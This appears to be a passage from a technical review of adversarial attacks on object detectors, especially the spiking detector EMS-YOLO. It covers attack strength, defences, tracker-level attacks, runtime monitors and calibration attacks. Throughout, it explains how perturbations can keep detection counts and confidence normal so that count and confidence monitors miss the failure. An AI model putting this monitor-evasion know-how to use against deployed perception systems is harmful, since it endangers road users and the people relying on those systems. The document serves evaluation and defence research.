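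| Detector | Budget | Detections lost, DRR (%) | mAP lost (%) | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO | 2/255 | 75.4 | 59.1 | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | 4/255 | 72.2 | 81.0 | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO | 8/255 | 29.0 | 92.0 | +63.0 |
| EMS-YOLO | $\ell_2$, 10 | 89.6 | 87.1 | −2.5 |
| EMS-YOLO | $\ell_2$, 20 | 77.7 | 93.0 | +15.4 |
| EMS-YOLO | $\ell_2$, 30 | 62.0 | 96.4 | +34.4 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8/255 | 99.6 | 95.9 | −3.7 |
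| SpikeYOLO | 8/255 | 85.6 | 91.1 | +5.5 |
| SpikingYOLOX | 4/255 | 99.2 | 96.8 | −2.4 |
| Advanced SpikingYOLOX | 4/255 | 99.2 | 95.2 | −4.0 |

At the smallest budget, EMS-YOLO lost a larger share of its detections than of its mAP, probably because a correct box whose score falls below the confidence threshold is no longer counted as a detection but still contributes to the mAP.

Most surprisingly, doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised the detection count from 28% to 71% of the original, even though accuracy fell further. The $\ell_2$ results follow the same pattern less steeply. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, the detector lost almost all its accuracy but also 62% of its detections, so a count monitor would have had a much better chance of raising an alarm.

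Kang and Baek also tried the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which uses the margin between the model's raw scores instead of the sum of its confidences. QCI rose from −4.7 to +4.6 to +18.9 over the three pixel budgets. At the largest budget, EMS-YOLO had an mAP of 0.063 and had lost 69.1% of its detections. QCI therefore rose with the budget under both losses, but only the original loss preserved most of the detection count.

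### Variation between images

Because a test-set total can hide large differences between images, Kang and Baek calculated QCI separately for each of the 980 images on which EMS-YOLO made at least one detection before the attack. They used precision instead of mAP, because mAP is not meaningful for a single image. QCI was positive for 88% of the images, with a median of 33 and a range from −254 to about +1,300.

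An image's precision can fall by at most 100%, so a QCI of 1,300 requires a DRR of −1,200 or below, which means the attacked image had at least 13 times as many detections as the clean one. A monitor with an upper limit on the count would probably catch that. A QCI of −254 means that precision rose to at least two and a half times its original value, presumably because the attack removed mostly false detections.

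The median also suggests that many individual counts fell well below 71% of normal. If every remaining box on the median image was wrong, a QCI of 33 means that the image lost 67% of its detections. To have lost only 29%, it would have had to keep nearly two fifths of its precision. The overall loss was probably modest because some images lost detections while others gained many false ones. A monitor that tracks the average over many images could therefore miss the attack, while one that checks each image could raise frequent alarms.

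### Whether the attack had finished

The attack minimises the sum of the confidence scores across all of the detector's output cells. This objective favours suppressing detections, so the conventional detectors' near-empty output is expected and is weak evidence that they fail this way in general. Chow and colleagues' untargeted attack and OSFD have other objectives, and both made conventional detectors report false objects. Kang and Baek's description of suppression as the one dominant outcome of earlier untargeted attacks is therefore too strong.

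It is unclear why an attack that should remove boxes left EMS-YOLO with so many. Every change to an image that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255, so a perfect search could lower the summed confidence at least as far with the larger budget. More detections survived at 8/255, which suggests that the search was far from perfect. The steps were also twice as large at 8/255 and may have repeatedly overshot.

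Another possibility is that the sum includes thousands of background candidates below the confidence threshold, which together outweigh the visible detections. If 10,000 candidates had an average score of 0.01, they would total 100. Halving their scores would lower the sum by 50, while five new false detections with scores of 0.9 would add only about 4.5. The attack could then reduce the summed confidence, as intended, while adding wrong boxes to the output. Comparing the final summed confidence at the two budgets would help distinguish this explanation from a poor search.

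The results with more steps suggest that the search was poor. With 100 steps of PGD, QCI at 8/255 fell from +63.0 to +5.6. With 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, QCI fell to +0.4 and EMS-YOLO lost 89.0% of its detections. DRR also rose steadily with the number of PGD steps.

Kang and Baek nevertheless conclude that Quality Corruption persists at 100 steps and that the 10-step attack was not under-optimised. Their figures make this hard to accept. If the 100-step PGD attack removed about 90% of mAP, as the 10-step and APGD attacks did, it must have removed about 85% of the detections. They classify SpikeYOLO's almost identical result at the same budget, a DRR of 85.6% and a QCI of +5.5, as suppression with a small asymmetry.

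They also describe the 10-step attack as both the most damaging and the least detectable. A count monitor would find it harder to detect than APGD, because it lost 29% of detections while APGD lost 89%. It is unclear whether it also did more damage. Final mAP was 0.042 after the 10-step attack and 0.056 after APGD, a gap of 0.014, while clean mAP varied by up to 0.03 between runs. Scores close to zero may vary less than clean scores, but it would take repeated runs to establish which attack did more damage.

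The step-count results weaken the idea that spiking arithmetic makes the detector fail differently, because it fails in the usual way when the attack runs for more steps. The vulnerability remains, however, because an attacker with full access to EMS-YOLO can evade a monitor of the total detection count by stopping after 10 steps.

### The difficulty of attacking through pulses

A poor search would not be surprising in a spiking network. PGD needs to know how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, but a pulse either occurs or does not. Its derivative with respect to the membrane potential is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Engineers get around this by substituting an invented derivative, called a surrogate gradient, when they train or attack the network. For EMS-YOLO, Su and colleagues used a rectangle of width $a$:

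$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial V} \approx \begin{cases} 1/a & \text{if } |V - V_{\text{th}}| \le a/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 1 and a width of 1, a unit with a potential of 0.6 contributes to the attack's gradient, but a unit with a potential of 0.4 does not, even if a few more steps could push it over the threshold. A wider rectangle would include the second unit but would approximate the actual jump less closely.

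Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, developed an attack that adjusts the surrogate's width during the search. It sets a separate width for every unit, time step and input, based on how far the unit's potential has recently been from its threshold. They combined this with a version of PGD that adapts its step sizes to unstable gradients.

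Their tests used image classifiers, most of them trained to resist attacks. On one such classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, APGD with the surrogate from training succeeded 75.4% of the time, and the new method succeeded 88.4% of the time. For a network with another type of spiking unit, success rose from 78.6% to 98.6%, so almost all of its apparent resistance came from the weakness of the earlier attack. Wang and colleagues call this false robustness.

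Success rates also depended on the number of steps and were still rising slightly after 1,000. Two earlier methods for estimating gradients had beaten the basic surrogate in tests with 10 steps of PGD, but the surrogate beat them in Wang and colleagues' longer tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier comparisons measured how quickly an attack starts to work rather than how strong it eventually becomes. Kang and Baek's main result also comes from 10 steps of PGD.

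The type of surrogate could be another cause, although Kang and Baek list it among the explanations that their controls rule out. The rectangular function that EMS-YOLO uses in training was the weakest of the five that Wang and colleagues compared at fixed widths. Attacks with it succeeded 77.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, against 84.0% for the best alternative, but the gap on CIFAR-100 was only about 1.4 percentage points. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) also found large differences between surrogates, in experiments that changed only the gradient calculation, not the network's output.

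In Kang and Baek's tests, EMS-YOLO ran for five time steps, and one fixed change to the photograph had to work across all of them. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* that most robustness studies of spiking networks use gradients averaged over time. Averaging can hide differences between the gradients at each step.

All of this evidence comes from classifiers, which output one label instead of a list of boxes, so it does not prove that the attack on EMS-YOLO had the same problem. Running Wang and colleagues' attack on EMS-YOLO with the same confidence-lowering objective would test this directly. If nearly all detections disappeared, the preserved count would look like a product of the 10-step search. If wrong boxes remained after the attack converged, the case for a different mode of failure would be much stronger.

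### The case for trusting the gradients

Kang and Baek consider whether EMS-YOLO has obfuscated gradients, which mislead an attacker and make a model look more robust than it is. They reject this explanation for three reasons, the first of which is how attacks transferred between models. When a model's gradients are misleading, an attack computed on another model often works better than a direct one, but Kang and Baek found that transferred attacks worked worse. Perturbations from other detectors did not cause Quality Corruption in EMS-YOLO, and Kang and Baek describe transfer in both directions as inert.

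This is useful evidence that EMS-YOLO does not produce wrong boxes in response to just any disturbance of up to 8/255. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the gradients, because attacks can transfer badly for other reasons, as TOG's did between two implementations of the same YOLOv3 detector. Calling the transferred attacks "inert" is also doubtful, because that description is based on QCI. Attacks transferred into EMS-YOLO had a QCI of −13 or below, so unless they improved its accuracy, they removed at least 13% of its detections. Attacks transferred out of it had a QCI near zero, which could mean either no effect or a complete loss of output.

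Their next argument comes from an experiment they call the Focused Membrane Probe. It adds a term to the attack that rewards changes in the membrane potentials of the spiking layers. The attacker minimises

$$C(x+\delta) - \lambda\, M(\delta)$$

$C$ is the summed confidence. $M$ is the mean squared difference between a layer's potentials with and without the perturbation, averaged over all spiking layers, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Minimising the expression lowers confidence and pushes the potentials away from their normal values. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and a budget of 8/255, the probe increased the loss of mAP on EMS-YOLO from 92.0% to 94.4%. On the other three spiking detectors, the change was at most 0.5 percentage points. Kang and Baek conclude that membrane potentials are a point of attack only in EMS-YOLO, and that its gradients must be informative for the probe to have such a selective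 effect.

The effect is too small to support such a strong conclusion. A gain of 2.4 percentage points on a clean mAP of 0.528 is about 0.013, less than half of the variation between clean runs. Two of the other detectors also had little room for a gain because they had already lost more than 95% of their mAP at half the budget. The probe also relies on surrogate gradients, so even a reliable gain would show only that these gradients carry some information. They could still be too inaccurate for 10 steps to be enough.

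The remaining argument is that DRR rises with the number of steps. A completely uninformative gradient would not produce such a steady trend, so this counts against the most extreme form of obfuscation. But the same trend would appear if the gradient was usable but poor and the 10-step attack had stopped too early. Together, the three arguments make it unlikely that EMS-YOLO's gradients are useless, but they do not show that the main experiment reached a stable result.

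### Purification and adversarial training on EMS-YOLO

Kang and Baek report that five standard components for protecting detectors all failed on EMS-YOLO: DRR, count monitoring, input purification, adversarial training and empirical certification. They treat the first two as failing by definition, since both measure the number of detections. These two therefore share a single weakness, which depends on the alarm limit. A monitor that raised an alarm after a 20% fall in the average count would have caught a loss of 29%.

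Input purification filters an image before detection to try to remove the perturbation. Kang and Baek tested ten filters. This run of the attack removed 31.5% of the detections without a filter and between 58% and 75% with one, so filtering made the failure easier to detect by monitoring the count. JPEG compression gave the best accuracy, with an mAP of 0.249. That is about six times the mAP in the main experiment and recovers roughly two fifths of what the attack had removed, although Kang and Baek conclude that purification restores nothing. It is still less than half of the clean score, which is too low for most uses. An attacker who included the filter in the gradient calculation would probably reduce it further.

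Adversarial training had a worse result. Kang and Baek trained EMS-YOLO on attacked images from subsets of 2,000 photographs, with five different learning rates. At the highest rate, it lost nearly all ability to detect objects within three epochs (passes through the training images). At a rate ten times lower, they followed it for 20 epochs:

| Epoch | mAP, clean images | mAP under PGD |
|---|---|---|
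| 0 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

QCI fell from +67 to −33 over this period only because the attack now removed 82% of the detections instead of 24%. The detector had lost accuracy without becoming robust. SpikingYOLOX, trained the same way, showed the usual trade-off of lower accuracy on clean images and higher accuracy under attack. Kang and Baek take this as a sign that the problem lies in EMS-YOLO's arithmetic rather than the training procedure. However, the two networks may need different settings, and a comparison run on 2,000 clean images would have shown how much accuracy EMS-YOLO loses from retraining alone.

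The quality of the training attacks may matter too. Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial training of spiking networks usually relies on weak attacks, 5 to 10 steps of PGD with the ordinary surrogate, which severely limit what the network can learn. Any such limit would also affect SpikingYOLOX, so it could explain EMS-YOLO's small gains under attack more easily than its collapse on clean images.

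Empirical certification means testing a detector with the strongest available attack and treating the result as the worst case. Kang and Baek object that the 10-step attack is worse for the defender than APGD. For mAP, the objection rests on an uncertain gap of 0.014. For a count monitor, the objection is sound but easily addressed by testing the monitor against both weak and strong attacks and recording the detection count each time.

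### One detector so far

Quality Corruption occurred in only one of the four spiking detectors. Kang and Baek tested the other three under 18 combinations of detector, budget and type of limit, and suppression dominated in all 18. They conclude that, of the causes they tested, only the three chip conditions together remain a candidate, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from one detector whether the link is causal.

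The comparison with YOLOv3-tiny does not isolate the spiking arithmetic either, because EMS-YOLO and YOLOv3-tiny extract features with different networks, although they have related detection heads and similar clean accuracy. Kang and Baek point out that the other spiking detectors also have their own feature networks and still lost their boxes. A different feature network therefore does not always preserve the detection count, but EMS-YOLO's particular network could still be responsible.

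A closer match for EMS-YOLO is the conventional ResNet34-based detector that Su and colleagues compared it with when they introduced it. EMS-YOLO's 34-layer feature network derives from ResNet34. The conventional version scored an mAP of 0.565 and the spiking version 0.501. Attacking both with the same method would come much closer to changing only the arithmetic, but Kang and Baek did not include the conventional version among their controls.

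No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The nearest related work, from a separate group, is *Event Burst Trigger* (Baek, Lee and Lee, 2026), which also attacks SpikeYOLO. It assumes an attacker who can alter the training data, adding dense clusters of fake boxes and bursts of event-camera signals to some examples. (An event camera records changes in brightness instead of full frames.) A similar burst later makes the trained detector propose many false candidates. NMS removes most of them but takes up to 38 times as long, while mAP falls by less than 0.099. A monitor of the final detection count would show little change, but so far this is mainly a failure of speed, which a monitor of processing time could catch.

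Engineers also change the arithmetic of conventional detectors to fit them on small devices. Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning removes some of its connections. Kang and Baek tested both on YOLOv3-tiny, using 8-bit and 4-bit versions and removing up to 70% of individual connections. QCI stayed below zero in every test, meaning the attack removed a larger share of the detections than of the accuracy. They did not test 2-bit networks or detectors compiled for specialised chips. Other work on quantised detectors, such as *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025), covers noise, blur and compression instead of deliberate attacks.

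## Why wrong detections can be harder to notice than missing ones

Wrong detections are often harder to notice than missing ones when an attack affects a whole scene and the monitor counts detections. Such a monitor would catch YOLOv3-tiny's almost empty output at once but could miss EMS-YOLO's wrong boxes. For a single object, a missing detection can be harder to notice than a wrong one, and much of the research on monitoring detectors treats the missed object as the difficult case.

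### Comparing the output with expectations

Without labels, a monitor can only check whether the output resembles what correct output usually looks like. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes monitors that use past successes and failures, agreement with other sensors or earlier frames, or the model's own confidence.

A count monitor checks for a minimum number of objects, such as at least a few on a busy street. It therefore flags an attack that removes every box, but not one that replaces them with wrong boxes. To catch the wrong boxes, it would need another check, such as whether cars appear in their usual places or at their usual sizes.

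The argument also depends on how often correct output is empty. Before the attack, EMS-YOLO reported at least one object in 980 of Kang and Baek's 1,000 photographs, so an alarm for empty output would have gone off falsely on only 2% of them. But a camera pointed at a fence at night may record an empty scene for hours. If an attack hides an intruder from that camera's detector, the output looks normal, and a false box would be easier to notice.

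In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) computed a single perturbation that hides military and civilian vehicles from a YOLOv3 detector at distances of 1 to 4.5 km. They see hiding everything as a weakness of the attack, because a complete lack of detections could easily raise suspicion if the detector is also meant to find common objects such as people. An attacker might therefore do better to hide only certain types of object. They did not test this judgement with a monitor or an operator.

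Their measurements also suggest that an attack designed to empty the output may leave many wrong boxes. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of detections per real object, because the true positives ($TP$) cancel out:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{TP/N_{\text{objects}}}{TP/N_{\text{detections}}} = \frac{N_{\text{detections}}}{N_{\text{objects}}}$$

The last column of this table applies the formula to four of their results.

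| Perturbation budget | Recall | Precision | Detections per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 5/255 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 6/255 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 8/255 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

At 5/255, the attack reduced correct detections by four fifths but total detections by only about 15%. A monitor tracking the average count could easily have missed that. These ratios are rough because the published figures are averages with a wide spread. The results also do not change steadily with the attack budget. At 6/255, for instance, the detector reported fewer boxes, but most of them were correct.

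### Effects on trackers, planners and operators

In a self-driving car, a tracker usually links detected boxes from successive video frames into tracks, each with an estimated position and speed. A planner then chooses a path using these tracks rather than the detections from a single frame. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design, in which a Kalman filter predicts where each tracked object will be in the next frame. The tracker matches this prediction to a new box that overlaps it, and the filter uses the box to correct its estimates. The tracker starts a track only after an object has appeared in several consecutive frames, and deletes a track after a longer period without a match. For video at 30 frames per second, the paper uses recommended settings of 6 frames to start a track and 60 to delete one.

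With these settings, an attacker who wants to erase a car has to suppress its box for 60 frames in a row. If each frame were an independent attempt, an attack that had a 98% chance of working on each frame would succeed only about 30% of the time. The same attack would succeed about 90% of the time against a tracker that deleted tracks after five frames.

A misplaced box can disrupt tracking much sooner than a missing one. Jia and colleagues' attack erases a car's real box and adds a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the car's existing track and estimates that the car is moving sideways. If the predicted position drifts far enough, the real box will no longer match the track when it reappears. In tests on 20 driving clips, the attack needed two to three frames on average to succeed. With three frames, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with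 at most 25% for attacks that ignored the tracker.

An attacker can replace a car's detection box with one in the wrong place. A parked car can then seem to pull out into the road, and its false track can last for two seconds. Or a car ahead can seem to leave the lane, and the tracker takes 0.2 seconds to start a new track at its real position. The detection count stays the same in the first attacked frame because one box replaces another. In later frames the attacker can just erase the real box, which lowers the count by one for a frame or two. A count monitor would be unlikely to raise an alarm in either case.

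This attack depends on careful placement of its false box, and errors placed less carefully may not get through the tracker. *ControlLoc* (2024), which presents another attack on driving systems, makes a similar point about attacks that only target the detector. Suppose EMS-YOLO's five background boxes came from a video and jumped to new positions in every frame. With Jia and colleagues' settings, no false track would start and the five real tracks would end after two seconds. There would then be no tracks, even though the detection count was still five.

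If the false boxes stayed in place instead, five false tracks would start after six frames, while the five old ones were still active. The number of tracks would double for nearly two seconds, then return to five. In both cases, a monitor that counts tracks might catch a failure that one that counts detections would miss. Kang and Baek attacked separate photographs, so their results do not show how the boxes would behave in a video.

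The effect of mislabelling depends on how the tracker treats classes. *CORT* (2024) introduces a tracker that matches boxes only with tracks of the same class. If an attack relabels a car as a bus, the new box cannot match the car's track, so the tracker has to handle a missing car and a new bus. BYTEtrack, a comparison tracker in the same study, matches boxes with tracks regardless of class, so a relabelled box in the right place can continue the old track, leaving the number of tracks unchanged.

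A tracker's tolerance for missed detections can also hide missing boxes from a monitor that checks only the tracks. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a worked example in which the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor of the tracks would have only those last five frames to act. A monitor of the detections could start nine frames earlier, but it would also have to handle every brief miss that the tracker normally smooths over.

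Later stages often have no information about how uncertain a detection is. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), most models that predict how road users will move treat each object as either present or absent. A false box that passes the confidence threshold therefore has the same weight as a real one.

Some wrong boxes do not lead to dangerous decisions. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) argues that the critical errors for a planner are typically missed objects and overestimated distances. If a detector places an object too close, the vehicle tends to stop safely, although Jia and colleagues warn that an emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. When EMS-YOLO placed five boxes on background, it also missed all five real objects. Even if the false boxes were harmless, a planner would have faced the more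 dangerous error of missed objects.

The false boxes can still make those misses worse by preventing a fallback from starting. Rahman and colleagues describe how monitoring can trigger a switch to a simpler but safer system, a fail-safe mode or a human operator. If the trigger is a loss of output, an attack that keeps the detector producing boxes will not set it off.

There is less evidence about human operators. Van Lier and colleagues describe military operators who have to watch several camera streams while doing other tasks, which makes it hard to check every box. But an operator who looks at the picture might quickly notice a box around empty ground and overlook a small, distant vehicle that has no box. An operator who sees only symbols on a map would not see that the ground was empty. Whether Van Lier and colleagues' remark about suspicion holds therefore probably depends on what the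 operator's display shows.

### When a missing object is harder to notice

The comparison changes when an error affects one object instead of a whole scene. Take a street with 20 objects, all correctly detected, and a monitor that raises an alarm when the count falls below 10:

| Failure | Detection count | Count alarm? | Wrong boxes to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 boxes disappear | 0 | Yes | 0 |
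| Wrong boxes replace all 20 | 20 | No | 20 |
| One pedestrian's box disappears | 19 | No | 0 |
| One pedestrian gets the wrong label | 20 | No | 1 |

The count monitor misses both single errors. A monitor that examines each detection might catch the wrong label, for instance by running a second model on that part of the image, but it has nothing to examine where the pedestrian's box disappeared.

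A stricter limit on the count would not help much, because detectors miss many objects without any attack. *What's in the Black Box?* reports that Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects in COCO's validation images and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. About half of these were complete misses, which works out to 14% to 17% of all objects. Most of the others had a nearby box that was poorly positioned, mislabeled or both. Many ordinary misses therefore come with a wrong detection that a monitor could examine.

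*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) found that a YOLOv8 detector reported only 64.3% of the people in COCO at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The images contained four people on average, so the detector found an average of between two and three per image. One more missing person would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Zimmermann and colleagues use "silent failure" for a detector that confidently returns nothing when objects are present. This is almost the reverse of the EMS-YOLO example, but a monitor that checks the confidence of each box misses it because there are no boxes to check.

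Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether a detector's confidence can reveal that it missed an object. They used a detector that finds road users with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, and labelled a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 were errors. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random error frame as more suspicious than a random error-free one, so guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that ranked frames with lower maximum confidence as more suspicious scored 0.436, slightly worse than guessing.

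Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, which makes a high maximum score more likely. A detector can give a nearby lorry a high score and still miss the cyclist beside it. Their test used one simple summary of confidence, so others might work better. However, even a perfectly calibrated detector can miss objects. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) acknowledges that its practical definition of calibration leaves out missed objects. If nine out of ten detections with a score of 0.9 are correct, those scores are well calibrated however many other objects the detector missed.

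Monitors for missed objects therefore often use more than the detector's final list of boxes. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes a monitor that searches a traffic-sign detector's internal feature maps for strong activity in places where the detector reported no sign. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the detector's internal features with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model. When they used this comparison to reject suspicious images, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of people found in the remaining images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%.

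The problem remains hard even with this extra information. The best monitor in Yatbaz and colleagues' study, which used the detector's internal activity over four frames, reached an AUROC of 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames with errors, it also raised an alarm on 75.9% of the error-free frames. At that setting, about four out of five alarms in the test would have been false.

### A monitor that missed confident wrong labels

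Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor that caught a missing pedestrian but failed when the detector mislabelled pedestrians. Their framework, FAME, turns a written safety rule into a small program that checks the detector's output while the vehicle is moving. They tested it with a YOLOv4 detector in the driving simulator CARLA. The rule applied to any object classified as a pedestrian within a 30-metre cone in front of the car. The detector had to report that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it stayed in the cone.

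Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. In the difficult ones, the detector failed the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these (93.5%). The 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from about 79% to 99%, because there were so few failures.

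In one of the failures the monitor caught, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor flagged the miss because the detector had already reported this pedestrian, and the box then disappeared while the pedestrian was still in the cone. The rule covers only objects that the detector has already classified as pedestrians, so a pedestrian it had never reported would not have triggered it.

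Both failures it missed occurred because the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else. Yang and Wang give "statue" as an example, though this may be only an illustration, since COCO, the dataset on which they report the detector's accuracy, has no statue class. The rule covered low or inconsistent confidence but not wrong classes.

Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must not label an actual pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of every pedestrian. A car on the road has no such record, so it would need a substitute for the true class, such as another sensor or a second model.

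The 93.5% catch rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. Yang and Wang logged a failure when the detector's output broke the safety rule. The monitor checked a version of the same rule, so a high rate was partly built into the test. They also tuned the rule's thresholds on both ordinary and difficult cases, and they do not say whether the 200 test scenarios were separate from those cases.

None of the scenarios included an adversarial attack. An attacker who knew the rule could try to make the detector mislabel a pedestrian from the first frame, so that the rule never applied. Chow and colleagues' mislabelling attack shows that a detector can assign high confidence to such a label, at least on a still image and when the attacker has full access to the detector.

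## What confidence scores show under attack

A monitor that trusts a detection scoring 0.95 and treats one scoring 0.3 with suspicion works only if wrong detections score lower than correct ones. Kang and Baek's wrong boxes scored lower than normal, but Chow and colleagues' mislabelling attack produced wrong labels with scores of at least 95%. The attacker changes the scores that the monitor uses, and the confidence threshold then removes many of the low scores that might have revealed the attack.

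### Calibration and detection calibration error

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, write the condition for a well-calibrated classifier as

$$P\big(y = k \mid \hat{p}_k(x) = q\big) = q$$

Here $k$ is the class the model predicts for image $x$, $\hat{p}_k$ is its confidence in that class, and $y$ is the correct class. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this condition. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the model's predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

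The usual version for detectors, the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), replaces accuracy with precision:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{precision}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

$N$ is the number of detections and $B_m$ is the set of detections in bin $m$. Suppose a detector makes 100 detections on a labelled test set. Of the 60 that score 0.9, 51 are correct, a precision of 0.85. Of the 40 that score 0.6, 20 are correct, a precision of 0.5. D-ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.07.

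D-ECE does not count missed objects, so an attack can improve it. If an attack deleted the 40 boxes that score 0.6, D-ECE would fall from 0.07 to 0.05, even though the detector would have lost 20 correct detections. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* argues that the usual evaluation, which combines D-ECE with average precision, can lead to incorrect conclusions. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, criticise calibration measures that do not consider both localisation and classification. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, for example, boxes with IoUs of 0.51 and 0.98 count as equally correct.

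Many detectors are poorly calibrated even without an attack. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) describes modern neural networks as overconfident, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) found that trained detectors typically give unreliable estimates of their own uncertainty. To improve calibration, *Beyond Classification* (2023) adds an estimate of the calibration error to the training loss, which consistently reduced that error on COCO, VOC and the street-scene dataset Cityscapes.

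### Why calibration on clean images does not carry over

Calibration describes an average over a set of images, and it may not hold for images that an attacker has altered to produce errors. Suppose an attack on the detector in the example leaves all 100 scores unchanged but makes every detection wrong. D-ECE rises from 0.07 to 0.78, but the average confidence stays at 0.78, so a monitor that tracks average confidence would show no change.

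Recalibrating the detector on clean images does not stop an attacker from producing high confidence scores. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With a constant of 1.5, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.81. But if an attacker raises the original confidence to 0.99, the scaled value is still about 0.96.

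The most detailed measurements of attacks on confidence come from image classifiers. Obadinma and colleagues changed the confidence of classifiers while keeping every predicted label the same. One was a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 88.1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

| Aim of the attack | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Lower the confidence | 0.540 | 0.465 |
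| Raise the confidence | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Lower it for correct answers, raise it for wrong ones | 0.606 | 0.502 |

In theory, the ECE could go as high as $1 - q/K$, where $q$ is the accuracy and $K$ the number of classes, because a wrong answer can have a confidence of 1 and a correct one can have a confidence barely above $1/K$. For this classifier the maximum is 0.99. On a classifier for German traffic signs, the attack in the last row raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.419.

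ECE is a poor guide to how well each attack would evade a monitor. The attack that raised confidence increased ECE the least, because the classifier was right 88.1% of the time and near-certainty was mostly justified. Yet this attack would be the best at evading an alarm for low confidence. Average confidence was 0.996, so even if the wrong answers accounted for the whole shortfall from 1, their confidence would still average about 0.97. An alarm set at 0.9 would miss most of them.

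Raising confidence took more queries than lowering it. For images with an original confidence of about 90%, it took an average of 8.5 queries to the model to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. Both numbers are small for an attacker who can query the model freely.

Obadinma and colleagues credit Galil and El-Yaniv with identifying the problem in 2021, when they lowered a classifier's confidence in its correct answers and raised its confidence in its wrong ones without changing any of its predicted labels. They also describe 2023 work in which Emde and colleagues calculated worst-case limits on calibration error under attack. An engineer could use such limits to judge how far to trust a score, but they apply only within the assumed perturbation budget.

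Obadinma and colleagues tested a defence that raises low confidence scores, on the assumption that the classifier is usually right. It was one of the most effective they tested, but it would be a bad choice for exposing silent failures in a detector because it would also raise the scores of wrong boxes.

The classifier results show that an attacker can change confidence independently of correctness, but they do not show how often this would work on a detector without changing the number of detections.

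### The scores that the threshold hides

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, an operator sees only detections that score at least 0.5, no matter how many others have fallen below that. User studies cited by Obadinma and colleagues found that people rely more on a model when it reports high confidence, so hiding the low scores can make an attacked detector look more trustworthy than it is.

The threshold can also hide a large fall in average confidence. Suppose a detector reports ten boxes, five scoring 0.9 and five scoring 0.6, for an average of 0.75. An attack lowers every score by 0.2. The first five boxes now score 0.7 and stay in the output, while the other five score 0.4 and fall below the threshold. The average over all ten drops to 0.55, but the average over the boxes still reported is 0.70.

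A monitor that counts detections could flag the loss of five boxes. But if the attack also added five false boxes with scores of 0.8, the output would again contain ten boxes with an average score of 0.75. A monitor that tracked both the count and the average confidence would then raise no alarm, although half of the output was false.

In this case, logging candidates below the threshold would record the five correct boxes with scores of 0.4, but it would also fill the log with ordinary background candidates.

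### How the threshold can decide the type of failure

The same attacked image can appear to show different kinds of failure at different thresholds. Suppose a photograph contains one person, whom the detector normally finds with a score of 0.9. An attack lowers the score of the correct box to 0.35 and raises a candidate on the background to 0.45:

| Threshold | Output under attack | Detection count | Type of failure |
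|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Correct box and false box | 2 | Fabrication |
| 0.4 | False box only | 1 | Wrong box replaces correct one |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0 | Suppression |

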